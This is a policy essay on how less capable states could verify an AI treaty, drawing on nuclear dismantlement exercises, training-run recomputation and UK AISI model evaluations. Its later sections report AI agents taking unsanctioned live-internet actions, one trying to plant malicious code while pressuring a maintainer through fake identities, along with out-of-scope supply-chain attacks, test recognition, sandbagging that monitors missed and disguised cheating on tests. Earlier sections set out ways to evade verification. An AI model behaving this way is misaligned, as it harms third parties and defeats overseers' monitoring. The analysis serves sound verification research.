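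A longer suspension of intelligence sharing could matter a great deal, and an AI treaty would give an ally a clear reason to impose one if that ally were itself suspected of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to catch Chinese violations, and China to catch American ones, because each would want to expose the other. This is plausible while the two are rivals, but less so if they have made a private bargain or if Washington withholds evidence against Beijing to protect a trade negotiation.

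A less capable state can reduce this risk by getting images from companies in several countries or from a jointly owned satellite, and by keeping its own copies. After a suspension, an analyst could still use the old images to see when the ground was cleared and how many cooling units had arrived, but not whether the fans were currently running.

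## Inspecting data centres and checking declared computation

Inspectors need to enter a data centre or read its records to learn whether its chips are training a new model, and both require the operator's consent. Inspectors from a less capable state would also be checking machines that nobody in their own country can build. Norway, which has never had nuclear weapons, faced much the same difficulty in 2007, when it began working with Britain, which has them, on ways to confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead.

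### The UK–Norway Initiative

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids those other states from seeking such help. A Norwegian inspector who learned too much about a British warhead could therefore put both countries in breach. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe how they practised warhead inspections without this risk. They invented a nuclear-armed country, Torland, which promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania to follow the dismantlement of one of them, with radioactive cobalt in place of the plutonium. The Norwegians played Torland and the British played Luvania, which helped to keep real weapons knowledge out of the exercise and let each side see the problem from the other's position.

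After a preparatory visit in December 2008, the British inspectors went to a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in June 2009 and followed the dismantling over several days. Because they could not look at the bomb's core, they tried to keep an unbroken record, called a chain of custody, showing that the object in the last sealed container was the one that had arrived in the first. They swept the rooms for radiation, sealed them, and checked almost everything that went in or out. Each seal carried glitter set in glue, in a random pattern that is hard to copy. The inspectors could photograph the pattern and later flip between the old and new pictures to see whether anyone had replaced the seal.

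Torland's staff took precautions too. They collected phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the notes afterwards. They supplied all the equipment for the high-security area and made the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched.

The most important piece of equipment was an information barrier, which gives an inspector the agreed answer and hides everything else. A detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays from a closed container, and a small computer compared them with those expected from the declared material. It showed a green light for a match or a red light for anything else, then deleted the data. The two countries designed the barrier together, and each built a copy from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace a module and could check the parts for alterations.

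The light was green all four times, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Covers that hid secret tools could also have hidden a container for smuggling material out. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. More seriously, nobody authenticated the equipment that the host supplied, and none of the checks could establish that the object was an Odin bomb. Norway and Britain call this the initialisation problem but did not solve it.

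Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, even though Torland could have diverted material at several points. The teams had become friendlier as the week went on, which may have influenced their judgement. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) later distinguished trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to notice cheating, which can be very low even when a state trusts the other side a great deal.

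In December 2010 the Norwegians became the inspectors at a building belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. They provided no building plans, and their ambiguous descriptions caused misunderstandings about what the building was for. They also refused to explain how the weapon container was made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether the seals or the detector would work on it. Fire and explosives rules reduced the time available for the inspection. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture and no suitable plan for using the detector.

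This failure is more useful than the success of the year before, because a lack of weapons expertise doesn't explain most of it. An American inspector without the plans would have struggled too. Similarly, if a data centre's operator refused to explain how the chips were connected, a Kenyan inspector might learn about as little as an American one. A weaker state can address this by negotiating hard beforehand. Norway and Britain concluded that improvised visits were unlikely to be worth much, and that the parties should agree on procedures, definitions and rights of access before anyone arrives.

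The two countries then developed the barrier for real plutonium. The new version calculated the ratio of two plutonium isotopes and reported only whether it was above an agreed threshold, since the exact ratio might be secret. They tested it in 2012 on samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014. They also wrote the software in both an ordinary programming language and code much closer to machine instructions, to see which would be easier to authenticate. They stress that the result is a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

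*The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, credits the project more for its diplomacy than for its technology. Britain did far more verification research with the United States in the same years, with much less publicity. Britain's own research budget was only about £2–3 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of its planned nuclear weapons spending. The paper adds that the Nordic countries would not want to provide diplomatic cover for nuclear powers with no serious plans to disarm. A small country invited to help design AI inspections should probably ask how much money the frontier state is putting in.

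Even so, Norway's engineers helped design and build a working instrument without receiving weapons secrets, and the British participants said the Norwegians had challenged some long-standing opinions. This is decent evidence that a state can help check a technology it doesn't possess, but weaker evidence that it would detect cheating.

### Exercises with more countries

Sweden and the United States joined Norway and Britain in 2015 to form the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Their first large exercise, LETTERPRESS, lasted two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, by Smartt, describes five planning groups with members from all four countries. The groups covered management, procedures, the simulation, technology and training. The organisers used the casings of a retired British bomb,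 the WE177.

Earlier exercises had followed one weapon to its destruction. The LETTERPRESS exercise covered the period between withdrawing warheads from service and delivering them for dismantlement, while other warheads stayed in use. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the teams also tested ways to confirm that the host had declared everything on the site. LETTERPRESS is closer than the earlier exercises to the problem in a data centre, where most of the chips would keep working after the inspectors left.

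Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* that nuclear and non-nuclear states could both contribute to verification. Outsiders had little evidence to assess this conclusion because the partners had published no detailed report on the exercise by 2019. FIIA also noticed that the Quad had gone from promising a "model verification protocol" to promising "model verification strategies", and suspected that the UK and US preferred the vaguer wording.

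The four countries continued their exercises, and in October 2024 Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, DSA, reported on one for about 40 people at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The exercise focused on continuous monitoring as a way to show that a site was not secretly producing or maintaining weapons, whereas earlier exercises had mostly practised single visits. An AI treaty would need continuous monitoring even more, because an operator can switch a data centre to different work minutes after a visit ends.

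The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, lead a larger group of 25 countries, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), according to the Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*. Non-nuclear states have had real responsibility in it. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* lists the co-chairs of its three working groups as the Netherlands and Britain; Australia and Poland; and Sweden and the United States. In 2019 France and Germany ran an exercise at Jülich in Germany, where people from 11 countries acted as inspectors, hosts or evaluators, as Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues describe. The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* also mentions a second exercise there in 2022 and two campaigns in Belgium to test measuring equipment.

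IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that several countries together should be able to monitor the dismantling of a warhead without spreading secrets, although hard problems remain. This evidence comes from exercises, however, and governments that volunteer for an exercise have little reason to obstruct it. A frontier state under suspicion might have a great deal to hide.

### An AI inspection step by step

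The operator of a data centre with 30,000 AI chips might declare a single training run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into confirming that the operator has described this work accurately and confirming that no large amount of undeclared work is going on, there or elsewhere.

The operator's declaration includes a list of its chips with their serial numbers and positions, a plan of the network that connects them, and a schedule of their work. The network plan matters because in 2010 the Norwegians could not design an inspection without one.

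Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, because this needs no new technology. Inspectors could open a random sample of servers rather than every one. If a site had 3,750 servers of eight chips each, and the operator had secretly removed the chips from 1% of the servers, opening 300 at random would find at least one empty server about 96% of the time.

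Keeping the chips in place afterwards is harder. Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, mostly because of faulty hardware. Technicians at a similar site would often have to break seals to replace parts, and they could remove a working chip each time. Inspectors would need a rule to prevent this, such as keeping every failed chip on site until someone has checked it.

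Chips might also report their own location. A chip answers messages from several servers around the world, and the time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted the key could make a missing chip appear to be in its proper place.

Inspectors could watch network traffic to check the limit on connections between chips that Scher and Thiergart propose. The limit would let chips run a finished model but not efficiently train a large one together. In their example, each group has 128 chips, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to other groups. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to anyone's code.

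A limit of one megabyte a second on the data leaving each group of chips would still let the group write 100,000 words or word fragments a second. If a model has a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, a full set of training updates at two bytes each comes to two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at that rate. Training normally needs many thousands of these exchanges. However, a developer who compressed the updates a thousandfold could complete each exchange in 33 minutes, and if the whole run used only 200 exchanges, they would take under five days in total. It is uncertain whether a frontier model would train well under those conditions, but inspectors would have to allow for the possibility and lower the limit as methods improved.

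To record what was computed, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model during training, calculates a short fingerprint of it, and gives the fingerprint to the inspectors at once. Changing a single number in the snapshot would produce a different fingerprint, so the operator can't alter a snapshot later without being detected. The fingerprint itself reveals nothing useful about the model. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and detailed proposal for checking training runs, would have the chips themselves occasionally save snapshots, so that the operator could not leave a computation out of the record.

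Inspectors could easily store the fingerprints of training snapshots, but storing the snapshots themselves would be expensive for the operator. Ten thousand fingerprints of 32 bytes each take up 320 kilobytes. A snapshot of a trillion-parameter model in training is about 12 terabytes, so 10,000 snapshots would take up about 120 petabytes.

### Recomputing a sample

Recomputation means repeating part of a declared computation to check that the operator described it accurately. Inspectors choose a segment between two snapshots, and the operator has to provide the first snapshot, the training data and the code. A separate computer repeats the work. If the result matches the second snapshot, the segment was probably genuine.

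Divide the run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal segments of 10^22 FLOP, and let 100 of them be false, meaning that the chips were really doing something else at the time. If the inspectors recompute 200 segments chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one false segment is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{9900}{200}}{\binom{10000}{200}} \approx 1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The work requires 200 × 10^22 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2% of the original run. On 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it takes 500,000 seconds, or about six days. A detection rate of 87% would meet the 80% minimum in the earlier deterrence example.

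The 100 false segments conceal 10^24 FLOP, which is also the size at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit a training run. Smaller deceptions are much harder to find.

| False segments | Computation concealed | Chance of detection with 200 samples | Samples for a 95% chance | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP | Almost certain | About 30 | 21 hours |
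| 100 | 10^24 FLOP | 87% | About 295 | 8.5 days |
| 10 | 10^23 FLOP | 18% | About 2,590 | 75 days |

A less capable state could afford some of this. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 1,000 would cost around $31 million and take 58 days to check the 200 samples. That is slow, but a few middle powers could share a larger cluster. The staff would need to know how to run other people's training code, a much more common skill than designing a frontier model. Cutting the run into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for 200 samples tenfold with the same chance of detection, as long as the operator could store ten times as many snapshots.

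The inspectors must choose which segments to recompute only after they have the fingerprints, or the operator could compute those segments honestly and fake the rest. They also have to decide how closely the results must match. Computers round their results, and thousands of chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so an honest recomputation can differ slightly from the original. A tolerance wide enough to allow for these differences could also let some forged results pass.

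Researchers have found ways to attack a version of this method. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that developers keep a log of model snapshots and training data to prove that they had trained a model. Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a forger could produce a log that passed the checks with less computation than the training would have taken. Congyu Fang and colleagues found further weaknesses in 2023. These attacks concerned disputes over who owns a model, not treaties, and some of them exploited the way the checker chose its samples. But an operator that could forge a convincing log with a tenth of the computation needed for the real training would have the other nine tenths of that chip time free for something else.

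Recomputation also cannot detect chips that the operator has not declared. Inspectors could repeat every segment of the declared run without learning of a second data centre 500 kilometres away, because that site produces no fingerprints for them to check. To find it, they would have to rely on sales records, satellites, informants and the other outside methods. The same applies to an undeclared room in the same building, although the electricity supply might reveal it.

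Even the declared chips can do undeclared work between declared jobs. Running 30,000 chips for 100 days gives 72 million chip-hours, and the declared run needs 69.4 million. The remaining 2.6 million would allow another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the limit in the draft agreement. An operator could believably claim that the chips were idle for repairs during those hours. Inspectors therefore want meters that show when the chips were busy, as well as fingerprints that show what they were doing.

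An operator could also lie about efficiency. If it achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed but claimed 35%, the declared run would appear to need another 10 million chip-hours, and the operator could use those hours to train something else. Repeating a segment of the run would expose the lie, unless the operator had supplied deliberately slow code. Baker and colleagues list predicting how fast a piece of AI work should run, given a description of the machine, among the unsolved problems.

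Finally, an accurately declared training run can still produce a dangerous model. Recomputation confirms how the operator made the model, but inspectors have to test it to find out what it can do.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues call their six methods of verification layers. Three use the techniques above, and the other three rely on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
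|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Basic versions already common | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs development; the best versions require redesigned hardware | Hard to install and secure |
| **Analog sensors** | Meters estimate total activity, and recomputation checks the declared part | Unsolved technical problems | Needs a separate, trusted computer |
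| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use | Staff may lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other purposes | Other states can't easily check the findings |

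A less capable state should be cautious about Baker and colleagues' description of the layers as "largely independent", because some of them could fail together. Analysing the data from network taps and repeating the declared work both require a computer that the two sides trust, so a flaw in that computer could disable two layers. Interviews and whistleblower programmes rely on the same employees, and a government that staffed a secret project with a few dozen loyal people would weaken both. Most less capable states would have to depend on an ally for much of the sixth layer. Equipment attached to known chips can't find unknown ones, so all three technical layers need some way to track chips from the factory.

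Some layers have also been tested more than others. Nvidia sells AI chips with a protected mode, called confidential computing, which is meant to hide a customer's data from the owner of the machine and prove which software is running. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the server processors that this mode relies on. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they read the signals passing between a processor and its memory, extracted secret keys, and could then make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The attacker has to open the server, which a data centre's operator can do at any time. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, don't claim to protect against this kind of attack.

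The network taps and sensors are less developed. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they describe had yet to be built or seriously tested by attackers, and that the technical layers would probably remain open to evasion until that happened. They ask for pilot projects and for competitions in which experts try to defeat the equipment. A less capable state could host a pilot or competition without owning a frontier model, much as Norway provided the mock laboratory.

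Researchers broadly agree on how long the rest would take. Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI in November 2024, estimated that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. The exception was a kind of add-on device that they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. A secure processor beside the AI chip would compare the chip's memory with the declared work, and an enclosure around both would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. Harack also estimated that a robust system would take a few years.

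They differ mainly on what to do in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. If no device can detect what the chips are doing, inspectors can stand in the room, count the cables and read the code. Harack puts more weight on running agreed code on private data. Scher and Thiergart's approach is available sooner, but it would require a frontier state to reveal much more, which states have refused to do in the past. A treaty signed in a hurry, perhaps after an accident, might have to start with inspectors and replace them with Harack's software later.

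### Trusting equipment made by the other side

An inspected state worries that the inspectors' device will record too much, while inspectors worry that a device supplied by the inspected state will show a green light whatever is in the box. FIIA considers this the principal problem with information barriers, and harder to solve than detecting the nuclear material. According to FIIA, it is also why the New START treaty between the United States and Russia used only fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that something was not nuclear.

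FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a joint dismantlement exercise by Britain and the United States in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process, even though the two countries are close allies.

A less capable state inspecting an American data centre would probably find American-designed chips, and most of the chips it could buy to check them are probably American designs too. A backdoor, or hidden function, in a chip might make it misreport its own activity. The state could not make a replacement, and if the United States controlled the keys for the chips' security features, the state would be relying on the United States to confirm its own compliance. An inspector checking a Chinese site full of Huawei chips would face the same problem with China.

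Norway and Britain chose joint design, in which both sides agree on every part of a device and each builds its own copy, so neither has to accept a finished product from the other. This works best for simple equipment. The UK–Norway information barrier was a portable, battery-powered unit designed to be easy to inspect, whereas an H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors. A less capable state should therefore want monitoring devices that are as simple as possible and separate from the AI chips, such as power meters, which are much easier to understand than the processors they measure.

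Random selection makes it risky for the host to tamper with individual devices. The host might deliver 40 meters, from which the inspectors choose 20 at random to install and take the other 20 home to dismantle. If the host needed five rigged meters in place to falsify the total, it would have to rig about ten of the 40, because it could not control which ones the inspectors installed. If the inspectors always recognised a rigged meter when they took it apart, the host's chance of escaping detection would be about 1 in 4,600. If they recognised only one in ten of the rigged meters they examined, they would catch the host about 40% of the time. Random selection also does not help against a flaw in the design, which every meter would share.

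Independent examination is the remedy for a shared flaw, and some less capable states are already good at parts of it. In 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and showed that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's main processor with a more advanced process than many people expected. Finding a backdoor in a few thousand transistors among billions is harder than identifying a manufacturing process. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design as an open problem. They also want chip makers to adopt open designs for the security features, so that examiners would know what they should find. A state without chip factories can ask the designer to publish these designs but can't force it to.

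The computer used for recomputation needs the same scrutiny, and it must also keep the developer's model, data and code secret. It could work as a larger-scale information barrier, reporting only whether each segment matched and then deleting everything. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides physically secure. Guards from both sides could watch the doors, and neither side could remove a disk alone.

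If nobody can produce a chip that everyone trusts, inspectors could repeat some segments on both American and Chinese chips. A false match would then require the same deception in two rival supply chains. However, the two kinds of chip would round numbers differently, so inspectors would have to tolerate larger discrepancies, which would make forgery easier. Developers would also have to adapt their code to run on both. Inspectors could also repeat a few calculations on old, simple processors, which are easier to examine but far too slow to repeat a whole segment.

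## Testing frontier models with weaker AI and borrowed access

If a rule applies once a model can break into a well-defended network, someone has to test the model for that ability, because checks on chips and training runs are not enough. The United Kingdom has no British-owned frontier developer, yet its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several of the strongest American models, some before release. AISI is probably the best example of a less capable state doing this work, though few other governments have similar staff or access.

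### What an evaluator needs

Developers usually release a model with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests. An evaluator who has only the public version can test how well the classifiers work, but can't distinguish a model that is unable to attack a network from one that refuses to. To measure ability, the evaluator needs the model with its classifiers switched off. The evaluator should also test the public version, because that is what most people will use.

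Seeing how a model reached its answer also helps. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, but developers don't always let outsiders read it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

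The computing power for an evaluation is fairly cheap, because the evaluator runs a finished model instead of training one. AISI's hardest test so far is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. A typical attempt to break into it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A dozen attempts would cost about $2,000, which almost any government could afford.

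The people who write the tests are harder to find. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from an American security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Another country could use Inspect, the testing software AISI has published, but it would still need specialists to design tasks and interpret the results.

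Finally, the evaluator needs to know that the tested model is the one in use. Versions with the same name can differ a lot. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos failed one of AISI's simulated attacks in April 2026. By May a newer version had completed them all, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Safeguards can also differ. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the public version had stricter protections.

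A treaty could require the developer to provide a fingerprint of the tested model, like those for training snapshots. Inspectors could then compare it with the model on the company's servers, but they would need to enter the data centre or trust equipment inside it. A capability rule would therefore require some of the same inspections as a compute rule.

### What the British tests found

In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on two kinds of cyber task. The first was capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was an attack on a simulated network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 connected steps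 and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. The test range also had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

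In July, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs. It switched off the developers' classifiers and let the agents (models that act over many steps without a person directing each step) use the internet to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to try to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

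AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm. But the team detected the transfers through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The instructions did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

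Another evaluator had a similar accident. OpenAI (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which a configuration error gave OpenAI models access to the internet. One of the fictional targets shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. If experienced evaluators make such mistakes, a new institute probably will too. A developer could reasonably refuse to give the institute a model without classifiers until the institute showed that its systems were secure.

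AISI then used a simulation to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the target uses. Other AI models stood in for the outside world, so no live system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, while the pre-release Astra, with its classifiers off, succeeded in 29.2%.

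Astra's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. According to OpenAI, it attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, presumably because the two figures come from different versions of the test. A treaty limiting such behaviour would have to specify the test in detail, or a developer and an evaluator could both report honest results and still disagree about compliance.

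Behaviour that occurs in 2 of 500 runs is easy to miss. If each run independently has a 0.4% chance of producing it, an evaluator has a 33% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs and an 87% chance in 500. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 750 runs, which would cost around $126,000 at the price of a typical Zero Energy attempt. A government could afford that. Time with the model may be scarcer than money, since Apollo had only three days.

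The Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, were the most surprising. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had modern defences and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security notes that nobody was responding to the attacks, that AISI had turned off some of the Windows protections, and that a router fault let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. But all three models faced the same range, so the difference between them is still striking.

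### Who controls access

AISI relies on developers' cooperation, so the company under test has a large say in how the test is done. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as voluntary. According to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview. AISI can switch off classifiers because it is what it calls a trusted testing partner. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

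Developers have reasons to cooperate with a good evaluator, which can find problems they have missed. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. AISI can offer similar expertise in return for access, but Kenya's government can't yet, and a developer would have little commercial reason to give it a special version of a model.

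A state might get access through a partner instead. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models. AISI also made an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026, which covers best practice and research findings. These are easier to share than a model that belongs to someone else. The institutes' international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July to work on best practice. Membership could improve a small institute's methods without giving it access to any frontier models.

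Even a developer willing to share access to its models may be unable to do so. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with safeguards for general use, by foreign nationals (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). The order also applied to foreigners in the United States, including many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. It believed the government was reacting to a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that this narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users.

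The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says that the flaw that prompted the order had been fixed by then. It also reports that the US government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company affected.

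It is unclear whether AISI lost access during those 18 days. The Nation Thailand's *US orders Anthropic to halt foreign access to top AI models* relays an Axios report that the United States meant to block foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. Under such a block, AISI would have needed a licence or an exemption because it is part of a foreign government. Neither Gold nor The Nation Thailand mentions AISI or any other government evaluator. AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when the unsanctioned behaviour in its tests began.

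An 18-day interruption is a nuisance for a research programme, but it could be much more serious for verification, because a monitor might have only a few weeks to test a model before its release. The US government has also asked companies to voluntarily give it access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners. If companies comply, a foreign institute could receive a model a month after the US government and shortly before the public.

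Evaluators who work inside a company might avoid some of these problems. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. An embedded evaluator could compare the tested version with the one in use, and might see models that the company keeps for its own staff. But these promises are voluntary, and there seems to be no public sign so far that either company has given such a place to a foreign government's evaluator. A Kenyan evaluator working in San Francisco would still be a foreign national, and another order like the one in June could shut them out immediately.

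### Limits that affect every evaluator

Even with better access, testers would need longer tasks to measure the most capable models. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, said in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks take more work to write, and timing skilled people on them is slow and expensive.

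Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, capabilities would roughly double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. An institute that copied last year's British tests would mostly confirm that new models could pass them.

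An evaluator can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to perform the task. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the evaluator may have used poor instructions or stopped too early. Mythos Preview's results on the cyber ranges kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and AISI expected further gains beyond it. This complicates a treaty that permits models below a capability threshold, because the developer would ask the evaluator to certify that the model lacks an ability.

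Some models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in 5% of all tests, and if it recognises 95%, in only 0.5%. AISI's results may instead overstate the danger if Astra attacked simulated targets because it had correctly worked out that they were not real.

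A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra would sandbag unprompted, but a developer trying to evade a treaty could tell its model to sandbag, or train it to do so whenever it recognised an official test. An evaluator with access to the model's internal numbers would have a better chance of detecting this, though no method for doing so seems reliable yet.

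Models sometimes pass tests by cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Someone therefore has to review transcripts of what the model did, and a single run may produce tens of millions of tokens. AISI has released software to help with this, but deciding whether an unexpected solution was legitimate or cheating takes expertise.

CAISI in Washington would face all these difficulties too. A less capable state also depends on foreign companies for the model and on a foreign government for permission to use it. More money for testing research would help both CAISI and less capable states, but it would not give Kenya the authority over an American developer that Washington showed in June.

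### Open models as checking tools

Anyone can download an open model and run a copy that no one else can later switch off. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the frontier. On cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

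An institute without special access can learn a good deal from open models. It can test them with and without safeguards, inspect their internals and repeat experiments as often as it likes. Testing can also cost very little. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a cyber range test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

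Open models can't show directly what a stronger closed model can do. At the doubling time of 4.7 months, a closed model with a lead of 4 to 7 months would handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open model could. But an average like this can be misleading about a particular task. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while its successor broke in every time it finished a run. An evaluator who had extrapolated from Sol's results might well have declared the network safe.

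Weaker models are more useful as assistants. A simple program can check whether an agent stole the right password, however sophisticated the attack was. A weaker model can help with questions that need judgement, such as whether an agent knowingly broke the rules, by reading a stronger model's records and flagging suspicious passages. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol this way to monitor Astra. Sol did much better when it could read Astra's chain of thought than when it saw only Astra's actions, so a less capable state with a good open model would still need the developer to release the chain of thought.

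The monitor missed things even when it could read the chain of thought. Astra's reasoning was often shorter than Sol's and left out evidence the monitor needed. In some impossible coding tasks, Astra described a way of cheating the test as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol more often stated that it was getting round a restriction. A monitor several months behind would probably miss more of these cases, but there seem to be no measurements of how quickly its accuracy falls as the gap widens.

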